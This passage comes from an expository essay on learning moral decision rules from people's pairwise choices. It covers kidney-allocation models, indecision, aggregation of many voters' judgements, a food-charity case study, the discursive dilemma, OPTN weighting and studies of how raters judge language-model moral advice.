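Cousins and colleagues also derive the model from five axioms, which are conditions that a person's choices might satisfy.

| Axiom | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | $H(x_1,x_2)=1-H(x_2,x_1)$ | Swapping the patients' places on the screen changes nothing |
| Weak transitivity | With $p=H(x_1,x_2)$ and $q=H(x_2,x_3)$, some continuous $f$ gives $H(x_1,x_3)=f(p,q)$ | The chances for the first patient against the second, and the second against the third, fix the chance for the first against the third |
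| Codomain span | For every $x_1$ and every $p$ between 0 and 1, some $x_2$ gives $H(x_1,x_2)=p$ | Every patient has a possible rival for every strength of preference |
| Noninteractive compositionality | If $x'$ and $x''$ each change a different feature of $x_1$, and $x'''$ makes both changes, then $H(x_1,x')$ and $H(x_1,x'')$ determine $H(x_1,x''')$ | The effect of changing two features follows from the effect of changing each |
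| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same, but only for features outside a chosen set $\omega$ | The effects may depend on a few features in $\omega$, such as whether a patient has dependents |

Complementarity rules out the behaviour of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who preferred whichever stockings lay on the right. Weak transitivity loosens the Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply along a chain, requiring only that some rule of this kind exists. Cousins and colleagues present the first three axioms as properties many people would want their choices to have, but they don't expect the last two to hold for everyone, or even for one person all the time.

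Their main theorem has four parts. The first part needs only complementarity and a set of possible patients that one could list. It establishes that anyone's choices can take the form

$$H(x_1,x_2)=h_{\text{out}}\big(h_{\text{inn}}(x_1)-h_{\text{inn}}(x_2)\big)$$

where $h_{\text{inn}}$ gives each patient a number and $h_{\text{out}}$ turns the difference into a probability. This looks like a discovery about how people decide, but it rules out almost nothing. To see why, suppose someone simply counts advantages and meets these three patients:

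- E has 3 dependents, would gain 5 years and has waited 4.
- F has 2 dependents, would gain 15 years and has waited 2.
- G has 1 dependent, would gain 10 years and has waited 6.

E beats F on dependents and waiting, F beats G on dependents and life-years, and G beats E on life-years and waiting. The person therefore prefers E to F, F to G and G to E, and no score that ranks the patients can match those choices. The proof instead gives every patient a different power of two. If E, F and G get 1, 2 and 4, the gaps between them are 1, 2 and 3. Each gap identifies one pair, so $h_{\text{out}}$ can work as a lookup table that returns whatever the person chose for that pair. The numbers carry no information about the patients. The formula can therefore fit any rule, however strange, that ignores the order in which the patients appear.

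The second part adds weak transitivity and codomain span, and it rules out much more. Every patient now has a single score and $h_{\text{out}}$ has to be an S-shaped curve, so preferences can't be circular. To get the Bradley-Terry curve exactly, Cousins and colleagues also assume that introducing a third patient doesn't change the ratio between the first two patients' chances.

In the third part, noninteractive compositionality splits the score into one editing function for each feature, as in the two-step formula above. This form can describe the person who counts any dependents as 1.0. The fourth part replaces that axiom with the conditional version, which lets the editing functions change with the features in $\omega$. Such a model works like a short flowchart that picks a set of editing functions for each patient.

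The last three parts apply only roughly to real experiments. Codomain span requires infinitely many possible patients, but the first kidney study that Cousins and colleagues used had only 81, described by four features with three values each. Their proof also shows that the axioms cannot hold for a person who is ever completely certain, so a model that satisfies them can only approximate a strict rule, such as always preferring the patient with dependents, with a very steep curve.

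More importantly, all five axioms are about choices. If someone's choices satisfy the first four, a set of editing functions and a sum will reproduce them, even if she went by gut feeling and never edited or added anything. The theorem therefore can't show that the model is faithful to her thinking, for the reason Hoffman gave in 1960.

### What the tests found

The evidence for faithfulness therefore has to come from the tests. Cousins and colleagues took their data on real people from an earlier experiment, in which participants made 60 choices a day over ten days about which patient should get a kidney. In one study, 15 participants saw patients described by dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. In the other, 40 participants saw patients described by elderly dependents, life-years, waiting time, working hours and obesity. After removing repeated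 questions and sessions with failed attention checks, the researchers had an average of 383 choices per person in the smaller study and 330 in the larger one.

They also simulated five deciders with known rules, based on those people reported in the kidney interviews. Each decider made 1,000 comparisons. One gave points for a longer life gain, for having any dependents and for waiting more than six years, then added random noise. Another chose the patient with dependents, breaking ties first by life-years and then by waiting time. A third counted how many features favoured each patient.

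The researchers fitted a separate model to each person or simulated decider on 70% of the comparisons, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Each editing function could only rise or only fall, so extra life-years could never help a patient up to a point and then count against them. In the models of real people, the editing functions could depend on the value of one other feature. The table shows average held-out accuracy for some of the models they compared.

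| Model | 15 people | 40 people | 5 simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Standard additive model with smooth curves | .87 | .84 | .88 |
| Small neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |
| New two-step model | .90 | .90 | .89 |

The new model and logistic regression predict real people's choices almost equally well. They tie in the smaller study. In the larger one, a typical person's test set contained about 99 comparisons, so the new model's lead of .01 in accuracy amounts to about one extra correct prediction. Accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to believe the new model's account of how people decided. Nor does logistic regression's accuracy show that people used weighted sums, since Dawes showed that such sums can predict well without describing anyone's reasoning.

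The simulated deciders provide better evidence. The new model beat logistic regression by .04 on average, although the standard additive model, which can also fit curves, came within .01 of the new model. For the decider who added noise to points, the accuracies were close, at .76 for the new model, .74 for logistic regression and .68 for a decision tree, but the fitted rules differed much more. The new model's curves jumped between zero and one dependent and again after six years of waiting, as the real rule did. Logistic regression could only fit straight lines to the number of dependents and the years of waiting.

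The new model failed to beat its rivals only for the decider who counted advantages. The example of E, F and G suggests this may be because counting advantages can produce circular preferences, while the fitted model gives each patient one score and so always puts them in order. The model would misdescribe anyone who decided by counting advantages, as some of the people interviewed about kidneys did.

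These simulations show that the model can usually find certain kinds of rule when the simulated deciders use them. They can't show that the 55 real participants used such rules, because the same interviews inspired both the simulated deciders and the design of the model. For real people, the claim that the model is faithful depends on its success with known rules and on how plausible its curves look.

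The results for one participant, P4, show how much we must rely on plausibility to choose between models. The new model predicted 78% of P4's held-out choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree. The study's test sets averaged about 115 comparisons, so the lead over logistic regression is only two or three choices. The three models gave quite different descriptions of P4.

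| What P4 seemed to do | Logistic regression | Decision tree | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care most about dependents and alcohol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mostly ignore past crimes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consider life gained only for patients without dependents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treat two dependents almost like one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use cut-offs for life gained and alcohol, depending on dependents | No | No | Yes |

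P4 closely resembles the imagined person who cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many. Logistic regression could not have found the last three patterns, because it cannot represent them. The decision tree works quite differently and found two of the same patterns, which gives the new model some support. The cut-offs are more doubtful, because a flexible model can fit a chance pattern in a few hundred choices as if it were a rule.

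Even if all five descriptions are right, they don't show why P4 made those choices. P4 may have thought that once a child might lose a parent, an extra decade of life was a minor matter. Or P4 may have seen the word "dependents" on question 400 and stopped reading. A hospital might want to respect the first reason as a value, but it would want to correct the second as a lapse. Keswani and colleagues suggest methods that could help distinguish these explanations, such as hiding each feature behind a box and recording which boxes people open and for how long, or tracking their eye movements. If P4 had never looked at life gained after seeing a dependent, the second explanation would be more likely. Nobody has reported such a test of P4, or asked P4 whether the curves looked right.

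Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested whether people understand or trust the model's descriptions. The 2026 paper by Keswani and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the model, still lists this as future work. Wojtowicz and colleagues have run a user study of a different model. A language model wrote possible reasons for each side of many moral dilemmas and condensed them into ten themes, including privacy. After making a choice, participants saw what the system inferred about their preferences and could correct it. In the experiment on moral dilemmas, with 450 participants, concentrating on these themes improved held-out accuracy, and using people's corrections improved it further. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves.

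Approval of this kind is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. People in the choice blindness experiments defended opinions they had never held, so people might also accept a plausible reason that had not influenced their choice. The themes came from a language model's suggestions about why someone might choose each option, and Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own choices in a similar way. The gain in accuracy is useful, but it doesn't solve Hoffman's problem that a model can predict judgements without describing how people make them.

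It is also somewhat unclear what the kidney model is meant to be faithful to. Cousins and colleagues write that their axioms describe an ideal process that a person would want to follow without constraints such as tiredness. Real people sometimes have circular preferences and sometimes choose whichever option appears on the right. A model that excludes these quirks may give a surgeon better advice, but it explains what she did less faithfully. Cousins and colleagues raise this question but leave it for later work.

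### Does describing a rule justify it?

Suppose the model perfectly recovers a surgeon's rule that adds 1.0 to the score of every patient from the surgeon's home town, which is worth as much as ten years of life. A patient from elsewhere who sees the curve will know exactly why she lost the kidney. She will also have a good objection to the rule, however accurate the curve is.

Doctors seem to judge such rules by their content too. Keswani and colleagues describe research finding that military medics will let a colleague make triage decisions even if that colleague accepts somewhat more or less personal risk than they do. But medics who ignore group membership are often unwilling to delegate to someone who puts patients from their own group first. A more accurate account of that colleague's reasoning would presumably make these medics more reluctant to delegate.

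P4 appears to treat all families alike. That rule is easier to defend, but it still needs a justification, because D has three dependents and the second and third make no difference under it. One interview participant reasoned that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. D could reply that each of her children would lose a parent. She can see from the curve what to dispute, but the curve contains neither the participant's reason nor D's reply.

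Dawes thought a formula could be justified without describing anybody's reasoning. He once overheard a woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on the basis of "mere numbers", without an interview. He argued that interviews don't predict success any better, and that people deserve the method that treats them best. He accepted equal weights if they predicted well. That defence works for predictions of grades, which can be checked a year later, but it covers only the parts of a kidney formula that forecast survival.

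Cousins and colleagues argue that because there is no ground truth for marking the model's answers, people have to understand and evaluate its decision process instead. This is a good argument for models with visible rules, because a bonus for the surgeon's home town could go unnoticed for years inside a neural network. But whoever evaluates the rule needs moral reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and a record of the surgeon's choices doesn't supply them.

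People may not want to keep their own rules once they see them. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but whose choices strongly favour graduates of elite universities. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether she wants to change the model or her decisions. If she changes the model, it will describe her past choices less accurately but better reflect what she is willing to defend. The surgeon might likewise delete the bonus for her home town, or she might look at the curve, decide that loyalty to neighbours is a good reason, and keep it.

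## What is lost between single answers and a rule for everyone?

Researchers fit most of the models described so far to one person's answers about two patients at a time. A hospital needs a single rule that covers every patient on its list, and it has to defend that rule to people who disagree. The rule can leave out some of what people care about, because a survey forces them to choose, shows them cases in isolation, or combines their answers with other people's.

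### When people would rather not choose

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports how people chose between two kidney patients who were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to pick someone, but most chose to flip a coin when they had that option.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced answers would give the extra drink a lot of weight. If nine people in ten pick the lighter drinker, the two scores must differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. At the invented weight of 0.10 per life-year, one weekly drink would count as much as 22 extra years of life. A model fitted to many comparisons would give the drink less weight than this, but the heavier drinker would still score lower because of a difference that most people were happy to ignore.

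McElfresh and colleagues tested how forced answers differ from free ones by asking 15 questions about who should get a kidney. The questions described patients by age, drinking and young dependents. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could flip a coin instead, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers. The share of votes for the more popular patient depends on how one counts those coin flips.

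| Group and method of counting | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% |
| Could flip a coin, flips left out | 89% |
| Could flip a coin, each flip split equally between the patients | 77% |

The first and last rows would differ only by chance if undecided people chose at random when forced, but the difference is statistically significant. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. Their forced answers therefore reflected a slight leaning, which looks the same in the data as a firm conviction.

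Such leanings can change who wins. In an invented example from the same paper, 16 people have to vote, and X beats Y by ten to six. When they may abstain, Y wins by five to four, and the seven who are undecided don't vote. X wins the forced vote because six of those seven lean towards X.

A second experiment looked at why people are undecided. Each participant made 40 comparisons, and 106 people used the coin at least once. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. For 29 of the 106, the best model was one in which people flip when the patients seem too similar. For 22, it was one in which people flip when both patients have a strong claim. A small neural network came first for 30, but for the typical person it predicted new answers slightly worse than a model that didn't use the patients' features. With only 20 answers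 to fit per person, the individual classifications aren't very reliable. Still, the results are good evidence against reading every coin flip as a judgement that the patients are equal.

When someone chooses to flip a coin between two patients, their reason matters to a hospital. If they flip because both patients have a strong claim, they may think a lottery is the fair way to decide, which would be an argument for holding one. But they may only want to avoid responsibility for a painful choice, which gives the hospital no guidance on what it should do.

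*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes conflict from indifference by adding up the case for each option separately. With the invented weights, the case for patient B over patient A is 1.3 (1.0 for two dependents and 0.3 for two more years of waiting), and the case for A is 0.5, for five more years of life. A weighted sum keeps only the difference of 0.8. Two patients who differ only by eight years of life also have a difference of 0.8, so a Bradley-Terry model gives the favourite a 69% chance of being chosen in both pairs, even though no consideration favours the other patient in the second pair.

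To measure conflict, Flanigan and Si divide the difference by the total. This gives 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.44, for A and B, and 1 for the second pair. In their model, a person is conflicted if this ratio falls below her own threshold, and indifferent if the total is too small to matter to her. Someone with a threshold of 0.5 would be conflicted about A and B, while someone with a threshold of 0.25 would choose B.

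Flanigan and Si also reread the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. One participant, choosing between ten more years for a patient with a dependent and twenty for a patient without one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The count of 18 is probably too high because the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech. Eight participants showed such signs in at least two of their three choices.

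To estimate how much is lost by forcing an answer, Flanigan and Si simulated people with known weights on five features. An algorithm picked informative comparisons and assumed that the answers followed a Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people followed this model when they had a clear preference, but answered by one of three habits when they were undecided. The table shows how much worse the learned rule's decisions were than the best available ones, as a share of what was at stake.

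| What undecided people did when forced | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chose at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by their most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the option more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, which should reassure anyone who only wants good decisions in ordinary cases. The errors in the weights were larger, at between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. For people who fell back on their most important feature, the weights overstated how much they cared about it in 38 of 40 runs. A hospital that published such weights to explain its decisions would misdescribe what people value, even if most kidneys went to the right patients.

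The obvious remedy is to let people say that they are undecided, which can be more informative than a choice. If someone prefers a patient with one dependent to a patient with five more years of life, we learn only that she values a dependent at more than five life-years. If she is torn between them, she probably values a dependent at about five. In simulations with a moderate amount of indecision, an algorithm that used these answers brought the total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions, where the largest possible error is 2. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014. An algorithm that received only forced answers still had an error of 0.16, even though those answers followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Discarding the undecided answers led to an even larger error of 0.34, because the discarded questions were not a random sample. Letting people say which kind of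 indecision they felt made almost no difference.

These gains are a best case, because the simulated people reported their indecision honestly and the algorithm knew what caused it. Real people may press the button to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge, and the participants in the earlier kidney experiments seemed to be undecided for several reasons. But the option is easy to offer, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's website already includes it.

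### When people care about the rule as a whole

Flipping a coin does not help if someone cares about a pattern that no single comparison shows. Suppose a hospital serves two towns, North and South, and will receive two kidneys. For each kidney, it must choose between two patients, one from each town, who are otherwise alike. A respondent who lives in North gives a weight of 0.9 to sharing the kidneys between the towns and 0.1 to loyalty to her own town.

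| Rule | Sharing | Loyalty | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kidneys go to North | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Each town gets one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both kidneys go to South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher now asks her who should get the first kidney. Sharing favours whichever of North and South won't get the second, but the question doesn't mention the second kidney. She therefore can't apply her main concern, and answers "North" out of slight loyalty. She gives the same answer about the second kidney for the same reason. A model that fits her answers perfectly will send both kidneys to North, a rule she would score at 0.10, when a rule she would score at 0.95 was possible.

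The example is adapted from one by Flanigan and Si, whose model explains what went wrong. They assume that a person has several priorities, each of which ranks whole rules. To find out what a priority implies for one case, they compare two rules that differ only in that case:

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x\to y})-u_j(F_{x\to y'})$$

Here $u_j$ measures how well a rule satisfies priority $j$, $F$ is the rule the hospital follows in all other cases, and $F_{x\to y}$ is $F$ changed to choose option $y$ in case $x$. Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly separable if $\Delta_j^F$ stays the same whatever happens in the other cases. Saving as many life-years as possible is separable, because five more years for this patient count the same whoever gets the next kidney. Sharing kidneys between North and South is not separable, because the $\Delta$ in favour of giving the first kidney to North is +1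 if the other kidney goes to South and −1 if it goes to North.

They prove that models which give each option a score and compare the scores, including the Bradley-Terry model, are a special case of theirs. In that case every priority is perfectly separable and nobody is ever conflicted or indifferent. They show that the total of any set of scores across all cases can be treated as a single separable priority, and that adding up the weighted effects of several separable priorities gives a single score for each option. Researchers who fit a Bradley-Terry model therefore make both assumptions, even if they don't say so. The model by Cousins and colleagues has a separate curve for each feature but still gives every patient a score, so it also can't represent a wish to share.

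Even with unlimited single-case comparisons, a researcher couldn't tell how much a respondent cares about sharing. Flanigan and Si prove that when the effects of a priority cancel out exactly, as they do for sharing, people who hold it give the same pattern of answers as people who don't, apart from the amount of noise.

A priority that doesn't cancel out exactly can be misleading. Suppose someone wants North to get 55% of the kidneys and South 45%, and each rule's score is minus the sum of the squared gaps between the towns' shares and those targets. Sending both kidneys to North scores −0.405, sending one to each town scores −0.005, and sending both to South scores −0.605. If the second kidney is going to South, giving the first to North improves the score by 0.600. If the second is going to North, giving the first to South improves it by 0.400. If she considers both possibilities equally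 likely, she will answer "North" both times. The fitted model then gives North every kidney, although she wanted it to have only slightly more than half.

Equal treatment is lost in another way. Suppose a hospital must choose between a patient from North who has waited longer and a patient from South who would gain more years of life, and then faces the same choice with the towns swapped. Equal treatment requires the hospital to favour waiting time in both cases or life-years in both. Either satisfies it, so it can't determine the answer to either case alone.

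Flanigan and Si's argument depends on how people answer a question that leaves out the other cases. In their model, people consider every possible rule for those cases and favour none. Real respondents probably do something simpler. They may remember that they gave the last kidney to North and pick South this time, or have their own local hospital in mind. A researcher would then see inconsistent answers and treat them as noise. Flanigan and Si suggest this could explain some of the inconsistency in real surveys, but they don't measure how much.

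A rule that leaves out these concerns is harder to justify, because Scanlon's test applies to principles for regulating behaviour in general. A patient from South has little reason to object to any single decision, since the other patient had an equal claim. Her strongest objection is to the rule, under which people from her town never get a kidney, and the respondent who supplied the answers would have agreed with her.

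Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe in words how the rule should behave, turning each description into a formula, and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. A respondent who writes "the towns should share" gives the researcher information that could not be inferred from her comparisons. But the translation is difficult because one sentence can fit several formulas. "Save as many people as possible" might mean saving the larger group in most cases or never failing to save it. When a priority's effects cancel out exactly, the researcher can't estimate its weight from comparisons even if the formula is right. The researcher would have to ask about whole rules, for instance by showing respondents how many kidneys each town would get under two of them. Flanigan and Si have not tried their proposal on real people, but a hospital could already run a fitted rule on last year's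 patients and show respondents the totals.

### Averaging a million voters

Even if researchers could capture each person's priorities perfectly, people would still disagree. The largest attempt to combine their judgements used data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people and described each option by 23 features, such as whether the people at risk were passengers and how many of them were elderly.

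Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers, using a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, and then averaged everyone's weights. In a new dilemma, the system chooses the option with the highest average score. They call this voting because of a theorem. If one model of this kind represents the whole electorate, the option with the highest score is at least a joint winner under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The designers therefore don't need to choose a voting rule, but this depends on first combining the voters into one model by averaging their weights.

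Averaging people's weights can reverse the majority's choice. Suppose the three members of a committee agree on 0.10 per life-year and 0.15 per year of waiting, but one gives 1.5 per dependent and the other two give dependents nothing. The first member scores B 2.8 higher than A, and the other two each score A 0.2 higher than B, so the majority favours A. But the average weight per dependent is 0.50, the same invented weight used so far, and with that weight B scores 0.8 higher than A.

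In these models, a large weight means that a person chooses very consistently, which isn't the same as caring a great deal. That makes it hard to defend this result by saying that the first member feels more strongly. A might also ask why a dependent counts as much as five years of life, and no committee member believes that it does. One thinks that a dependent is worth fifteen years, and the others think that dependents are irrelevant.

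The system's reported accuracy is high, but it is weak evidence that the system represents the voters. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a fuller vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten, so averaging was a good shortcut. Noothigattu and colleagues could not check the choices against the decisions the 1.3 million people would have made, which are unknown. Each person had answered only about 14 questions. In a separate simulation with 20 artificial voters, the method reproduced the group's true choice 84.3% of the time with 30 questions per voter and 92.4% with 100.

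The team expects much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out across so many people. That is plausible for random slips, but averaging over more people won't remove errors they share, such as the common leaning towards the lighter drinker when a coin flip isn't allowed.

Describing people's opinions is also different from acting on them. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that, according to Edmond Awad, who worked on both projects, the Moral Machine experiment was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues go further, saying that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions, though only when every technical and legal way of avoiding the dilemma has failed. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a credible decision isn't necessarily an ethical one, and adds that leaving out race and ethnicity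 is itself an ethical choice by the designers. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives.

### A food charity builds its own rule

A smaller project gave participants far more control. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors report surplus food, the charity's staff choose an organisation such as a food pantry to receive it, and volunteers deliver it. On busy days, each staff member who assigned donations had to manage more than 100. Because 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the food, the charity wanted software that would share it more fairly without making volunteers drive much further.

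Lee and colleagues built 23 models for three staff members and various donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Participants first chose between pairs of organisations in 40 to 50 comparisons. Those who continued also wrote their own scoring rule, and later saw it beside the model learned from their comparisons, without being told which was which. Ten of the 15 who got this far picked the learned model, and five picked their own rule. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of new answers, and the written rules 78%.

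The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and not from decisions about individual cases. The method also influenced what people seemed to value. One staff member found that comparisons made her think about daily problems such as travel time, while writing a rule led her to emphasise poverty and income. She kept the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

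The list of features partly addressed Flanigan and Si's problem years before they described it. It included how many weeks had passed since an organisation last received food and how many donations it had received in three months, so participants who wanted donations to be shared could act on that wish within a single comparison. Kidney researchers could likewise tell respondents how many kidneys each town had received recently. This works only for patterns the designers anticipate.

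The software combined the models using the Borda rule, a voting method in which each voter ranks all the options and each option earns points for its position. With three organisations, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none. If one voter ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, then *b* wins with three points to two for *a* and one for *c*. The method favours options that are acceptable to many voters. In the real system, the twelve highest-ranked organisations often didn't include any group's first choice.

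The voters didn't have equal power. All but one of the participants thought influence should depend on a person's role, and the team averaged their suggestions. Staff got 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since there were three staff members and six donors, each staff member's vote counted for about eight times as much as a donor's. The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues planned to include them later, but relied on the recipient organisations to speak for them, partly because the charity didn't have their contact details.

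The software recommended twelve organisations for each donation, and a staff member made the final choice. The screen showed each organisation's points, its average ranking by each group, and the features on which it came in the top 10%, such as a very high local poverty rate. The points and rankings accurately reflect the vote, but the highlighted features are less reliable as an explanation, because the screen would highlight a high poverty rate even if it had contributed very little to the ranking.

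Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those staff had made and, for some measures, with a random choice among suitable organisations.

| Measure | Staff | Combined models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 | not reported |
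| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% | not reported |
| Median poverty rate where the recipients' clients live | 18.3% | 21.6% | not reported |
| Median distance travelled | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | not reported |

By these measures the system did better than the staff on both fairness and distance. A random choice spread the food even more equally, so greater equality alone doesn't show that the models captured anyone's values. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because participants had generally favoured those areas. But this was a simulation, so it can't show whether organisations would have accepted the donations or volunteers would have delivered them. In 2019 the team had not yet put the system into use.

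The evidence about trust comes from interviews. Participants said that being included made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had discovered how hard the decisions were. However, one volunteer lost some trust in the charity, though not in the algorithm, when she saw that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. There was no comparison group, and the people interviewed had volunteered for a long study and stayed with it. The results may reflect the effects of spending a year helping to design a system more than the effects of being subject to one. For example, a pantry that joined later would see the screen without having had a vote.

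### A verdict that no shared reason supports

Both systems combine people's views, but neither ensures that the group has a reason for its decision. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examined this problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). In one version, a committee of three gives a patient priority only if she urgently needs a kidney and is likely to benefit from it. All three members accept this rule but disagree about the patient.

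| | Urgent need? | Likely to benefit? | Give priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. The committee refuses the patient priority by two votes to one, even though a majority agrees that her need is urgent and a majority agrees that she is likely to benefit. If she asks why she was refused, the committee can't say that her need isn't urgent or that she is unlikely to benefit, because it voted the opposite on both. The second and third members each have a reason for refusing, but the committee rejected both reasons. This is known as the discursive dilemma.

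The committee could vote only on the conditions and let the rule decide. The patient would then get priority, for reasons that a majority accepts, although two of the three members think she shouldn't. The committee could instead vote only on the outcome, which would respect the members' verdicts but leave it with no common reason to offer. List and Pettit proved that any voting method that works for every consistent set of individual views, counts the members equally and treats every question in the same way will sometimes produce an inconsistent or incomplete set of group judgements.

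The food charity's software resembles a vote on outcomes. It can report how each group ranked a pantry, but no single set of priorities explains the combined ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues' averaging is closer to a vote on the conditions, since it produces one set of weights and applies it consistently. That avoids contradictions, but the weights may be ones nobody holds, like the 0.50 per dependent. An institution that wants to meet the standards of accountability for reasonableness has good reason to vote on the conditions, because a patient can then challenge them one by one.

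Groups might also look for statements that everyone can accept. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, imagine one person who would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another who would do the opposite. Both could accept that one adult and four children matter at least as much as two adults and three children without any dogs, since the second person's choice may have depended on the dogs. George and Ozaki require a middle ground to be compatible with each individual statement and to follow from what at least one person believes. They prove that a middle ground doesn't always exist, and that there can be several that contradict each other. Even when there is only one, it may not settle the decision. In the example, the two people still disagree about the original choice.

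### What a transplant authority did with its comparisons

OPTN, the network that sets US transplant policy, faced all of these problems when it used pairwise comparisons to help design its new points scores. Its participants compared goals, such as medical urgency and ease of placement, rather than patients, as in the kidney research. If those were the only two goals, rating urgency as three times as important as ease of placement would give them weights of 75% and 25%. On the standard version of the scale, a rating of 1 means two goals count equally, so participants could record a tie but not whether they felt torn or indifferent.

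Asking people about goals brings them closer to the rule as a whole, but it doesn't show them what the rule would do. A participant can decide that urgency should get 30% of the points without knowing how many kidneys would go to each town, age group or blood type. Officials would have to simulate the policy to find out, and then ask participants whether they still agreed with their weights.

The comparisons also had to represent people with very different interests, yet most participants in the kidney exercise worked at transplant hospitals. The charity in Pittsburgh at least decided openly how much influence each group should have. When a survey pools all responses, a group's influence depends on how many of its members respond.

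OPTN treated the survey results as advice, and its lung committee gave survival after the transplant less weight than the community's answers had implied. A committee that can depart from the survey can also respond to arguments, but it then needs a reason for the weight it chooses. OPTN publishes its proposals for public comment and has to justify its policies under a federal regulation called the Final Rule, which requires them to rest on sound medical judgement, make the best use of donated organs, avoid futile transplants and promote patients' access to transplantation. Officials can cite the regulation as a good answer to a patient who asks why survival counts at all, but it doesn't specify how much weight survival should get.

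By late 2026 the kidney weights had not been used to decide who received a kidney, but the lung score is in use. A patient who lost points when OPTN's board changed the lung weights can dispute whether shorter journeys for donor lungs justify the change. If the weights had simply been an average of survey answers, she would have had no such reason to dispute.

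## Can a language model give a justification that holds up?

A language model can write a reason in ordinary words, which a table of weights can't. For example, it could tell patient A that two people depend on B and would struggle without her. A might find this persuasive even if it is a bad argument, and even a good argument may have had no influence on the model's choice.

### What raters prefer

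People have rated machine-written moral advice highly for several years. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) cites three studies in which it did better than human advice. Howe and co-authors (2023) compared ChatGPT with professional advice columnists, Aharoni and co-authors (2024) ran a modified "moral Turing test", and Dillion and co-authors (2025) compared a language model with an expert ethicist. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes the last result slightly more cautiously, as showing that a model can rival the ethicist in perceived expertise. "Perceived" matters because these studies measured how good the advice seemed to readers.

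Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, looked more closely at what readers like. They gave 12 published moral scenarios to six language models, which had to name the morally relevant features, weight them, say why each mattered, reach a conclusion and list any missing information. Twenty-two members of the public did the same for three scenarios each, and the team picked the best human answer to each scenario. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs. The team fitted a Bradley-Terry model to their votes to estimate the chance that a rater prefers a language model's answer to the human one.

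| What raters compared | Models significantly better than the human answers | Chance of preferring the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57% |
| Saying why they matter | GPT-4o | 54% |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama 3.3 | 55% |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55% |

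No model did significantly worse than the humans on any question. The models' leads were small, though, and only one model in six clearly beat the humans at giving reasons, the skill most important for justification. Raters also disagreed a good deal. On average, 72% of them voted with the majority on a given comparison, compared with the little over 60% expected from random votes.

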